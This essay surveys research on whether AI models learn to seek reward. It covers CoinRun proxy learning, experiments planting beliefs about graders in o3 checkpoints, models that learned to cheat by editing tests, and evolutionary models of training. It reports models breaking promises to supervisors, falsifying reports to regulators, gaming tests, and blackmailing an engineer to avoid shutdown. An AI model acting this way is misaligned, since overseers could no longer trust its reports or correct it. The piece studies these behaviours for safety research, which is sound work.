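In a well-known example of an agent learning a proxy, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game, and rewarded it for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned to move right, much as the agent in the imaginary maze learned to look for red things.

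In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that we shouldn't expect even a capable agent to want reward by default. Reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. If a robot earns reward for picking up trash, training strengthens the circuits that made it reach for trash when it saw some. The robot doesn't need a concept of reward for this to happen, just as the warbler on Mayr's porch didn't need a concept of reproduction.

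Which proxy an agent learns seems to depend partly on what is easy to notice. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences, then observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features strongly influenced the agents' behavior in those environments. Similarly, our genes lead us to desire things our ancestors could detect.

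The CoinRun agent couldn't have valued reward, because it had no concept of reward. Modern language models have one, since the text they learn from includes descriptions of how companies train and grade AI systems. Turner's argument still shows that a model need not value reward, but researchers can now test whether it does.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When the grader rewards the behavior developers intend, a model that wants a high score acts the same as one that wants to behave as intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which OpenAI's graders reward single quotation marks in code but its leadership prefers double ones. A second copy learned the reverse.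 Both kinds work equally well, so if each copy mostly used the kind it believed the graders rewarded, that belief was probably the reason.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explains that the documents describe two authorities with opposite preferences because, in early experiments with only one, models tended to assume that other authorities agreed with it. A model that learns what graders like might reasonably guess that users like it too, and then follow the grader's preference to please users.

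Telling a model about the grader in a prompt works badly, because models often suspect they are being tested. One wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Martin Randall raised the same problem about humans, arguing that a true fitness maximizer would deny being one.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then tried to identify which was which. They got all three right on short programming tasks. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model's training, not the method, because the training had to overcome an existing preference for the grader.

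They then studied four checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from early to late in a long run of reinforcement learning. None had been through safety training, unlike the o3 that the public used. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Their preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed much less, so they had not just become more obedient to everyone.

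In the most worrying test, which was about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks and that leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The last column of the table averages how often the first copy broke its promise and how often the second kept it.

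| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Sided with the grader on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 58% |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 89% |

A model that ignored both authorities would score 50% in the last column, because it would break its promise equally often in both conditions. The early checkpoint scored close to 50%, while the late one nearly always did what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

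Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency to act on beliefs about the grader. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained two open models on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. After this training, beliefs about the grader shifted one model's choice of coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 33. In the other model, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned cheating, so the first model had apparently learned something more general than how to edit tests.

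### How far to trust these results

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short coding tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on some of them. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. This was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model may only mean that the documents need more work, as theirs did. Olmo 3 may also have had much less reinforcement learning than o3. Still, the failure to reproduce the effect is a reason to doubt Meinke's statement that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking.

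Other models provide some supporting evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its training scores fell, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

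None of this establishes that any model values its score for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly, to include a model that pleases graders only to avoid being modified or to gain influence later. In principle, researchers could tell the two kinds of model apart by offering a high score that would have no effect on anything else. A model that valued the score for its own sake would still try to get it, while one that valued it only as a means would have no reason to. But the model would have to believe the offer, and a model that suspects most such offers are tests would be hard to convince.

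### Training as selection among motives

Some researchers now use the mathematics of evolution to predict what training will do to a model. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which in its simplest form is

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with fitness / average fitness

The right-hand side is the selection differential from the breeder's equation, with reward taking the place of fitness in AI training. The researchers trained a small artificial system on a reward that depended only on the quality of its actions, and gave some actions an irrelevant trait. The trait became more common when better actions tended to have it and less common when worse actions did. If no action had the trait at first, it never appeared. Similarly, training can't strengthen a habit of thinking about graders in a model that never thinks about them, but it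 can if the model occasionally does and scores better as a result.

Covariance is not the only thing that matters. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) derives a formula for how fast a behavior changes at the start of training:

rate of change = the sum of *μzr* over all the directions in which the network can change

Here *r* and *z* measure how strongly reward and the behavior are linked to a given direction, and *μ* measures how readily training moves the network in that direction. The formula closely resembles one that geneticists use for several traits at once. Under this formula, two behaviors with the same covariance with reward can spread at quite different speeds.

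Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to motives in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They compare three predictions about what a powerful AI will have: a desire for reward itself, a patchwork of drives that operate in different situations, or an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Any of these motives can lead to behavior that scores well, so training could reinforce any of them. Natural selection could likewise favor any of Carlsmith's three imaginary populations, which had huge families for different reasons.

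*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that this model does not account for how an AI's reflection on its motives could affect them. An AI might work out that it has been chasing scores and decide to stop, or to do it more consistently. People who learn how natural selection works rarely adopt its objective, but they don't usually give up the desires it gave them either.

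### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

A rough calculation shows why the variety of a model's training might matter. Suppose a model attempts 10,000 tasks, split evenly among 10 kinds. It can practice a trick that works on only one kind up to 1,000 times. With 1,000 kinds, it can practice that trick at most 10 times. But working out what the grader wants can help with any task. If the model does this on just one task in a hundred, it gets 100 rounds of practice however many kinds there are. That is a tenth of the practice it can get at the narrow trick with 10 kinds of task, but ten times as much with 1,000.

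In this simplified picture, the two get equal practice when there are 100 kinds of task. If the model initially thought about graders only one time in a thousand, equal practice would take 1,000 kinds. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a more detailed toy model, in which enough variety in the tasks makes reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, which should let researchers test arguments like this one. If the argument is right, it weakens the case for varied training, which was supposed to be part of the solution. The standard remedy for an agent like the one in CoinRun is to train it on levels with the coin in different places, so that running right no longer works,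 but this fails against a model that looks for whatever the grader is rewarding in each task.

However, variety helps anything that is useful on many tasks. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, also carries over well from one task to another. Wanting to do what the user asked is nearly as general as wanting to please the grader. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect narrow habits to lose, but a weaker reason to expect reward-seeking to beat the motive developers intend.

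Which of these two wins probably depends on how often they lead to different scores. The reward-seeker gains an advantage whenever a grader rewards something users wouldn't want. The model's starting point should matter too. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer dynamics," in which early tendencies grow as training continues. If so, developers could improve the outcome by making graders more accurate and giving models good motives before reinforcement learning begins.

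### Teaching the values that developers intend

Anthropic's researchers have tried to teach such motives directly. The company's earlier models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of training that might prevent this. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a model that used blackmail in 22% of trials still did so in 15% after training on examples of good behavior. When the examples also included the ethical reasoning behind it, the rate fell to 3%.

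In another set of training examples, the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, and no AI was in danger. Training on this set worked as well as training on a set 28 times larger that imitated the blackmail test. Training on close imitations of the test also did little to improve the model's results on separate audits. Anthropic's announcement, also called *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has committed blackmail in this test, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

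Advising a user about a difficult decision is very different from facing shutdown, so the improvement can't come from memorizing the right response to a particular situation. The perfect scores are harder to interpret, because a reward-seeking model that recognized the test would get one too. Højmark and colleagues worry that training against bad behavior may teach such a model what graders reward without changing its goals. A good test would be to give these newer models the invented documents about graders. If they stayed honest after learning that graders reward deception, that would be much stronger evidence that they value honesty.

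Researchers at OpenAI similarly reported that reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness improved models' behavior on a range of other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with one small open model but got much weaker results with others. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

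### Where models and humans differ

Selection could hardly make our ancestors want inclusive fitness itself, because they couldn't recognize it or get quick feedback on it. A language model has the concept of a grader, can often predict what one will check, and gets a score soon after it finishes a task. On this reasoning, models should internalize their outer objective more readily than humans did, so the fact that few people want more copies of their genes is weak evidence about whether models will want reward.

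The late o3 checkpoint went much further toward its outer objective than people go toward theirs. When the grader's wishes conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership, it sided with the grader about nine times in ten. If men valued spreading their genes that strongly, sperm banks would have long waiting lists of donors. However, the checkpoint may have wanted the score only as a means to something else. A model's attitude to graders may also change more from one setting to another than people's attitude to having children usually does.

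Early in training, models also learn what honesty and helpfulness are. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that this makes these concepts more likely to shape the models' motives. But models learn about graders from the same training text, so both the goal developers want and the one they fear are available before reinforcement learning starts.

Most parents love their children and give little thought to their genes. An analogous AI would care about the people it helps and give little thought to its score, which is roughly what developers hope for. Natural selection favored parents who loved their children because children carry their parents' genes whether or not the parents care about genes. Developers lack such a reliable link between the score and what they want the AI to care about, because a grader that makes mistakes will sometimes penalize a model for caring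 about the right thing.
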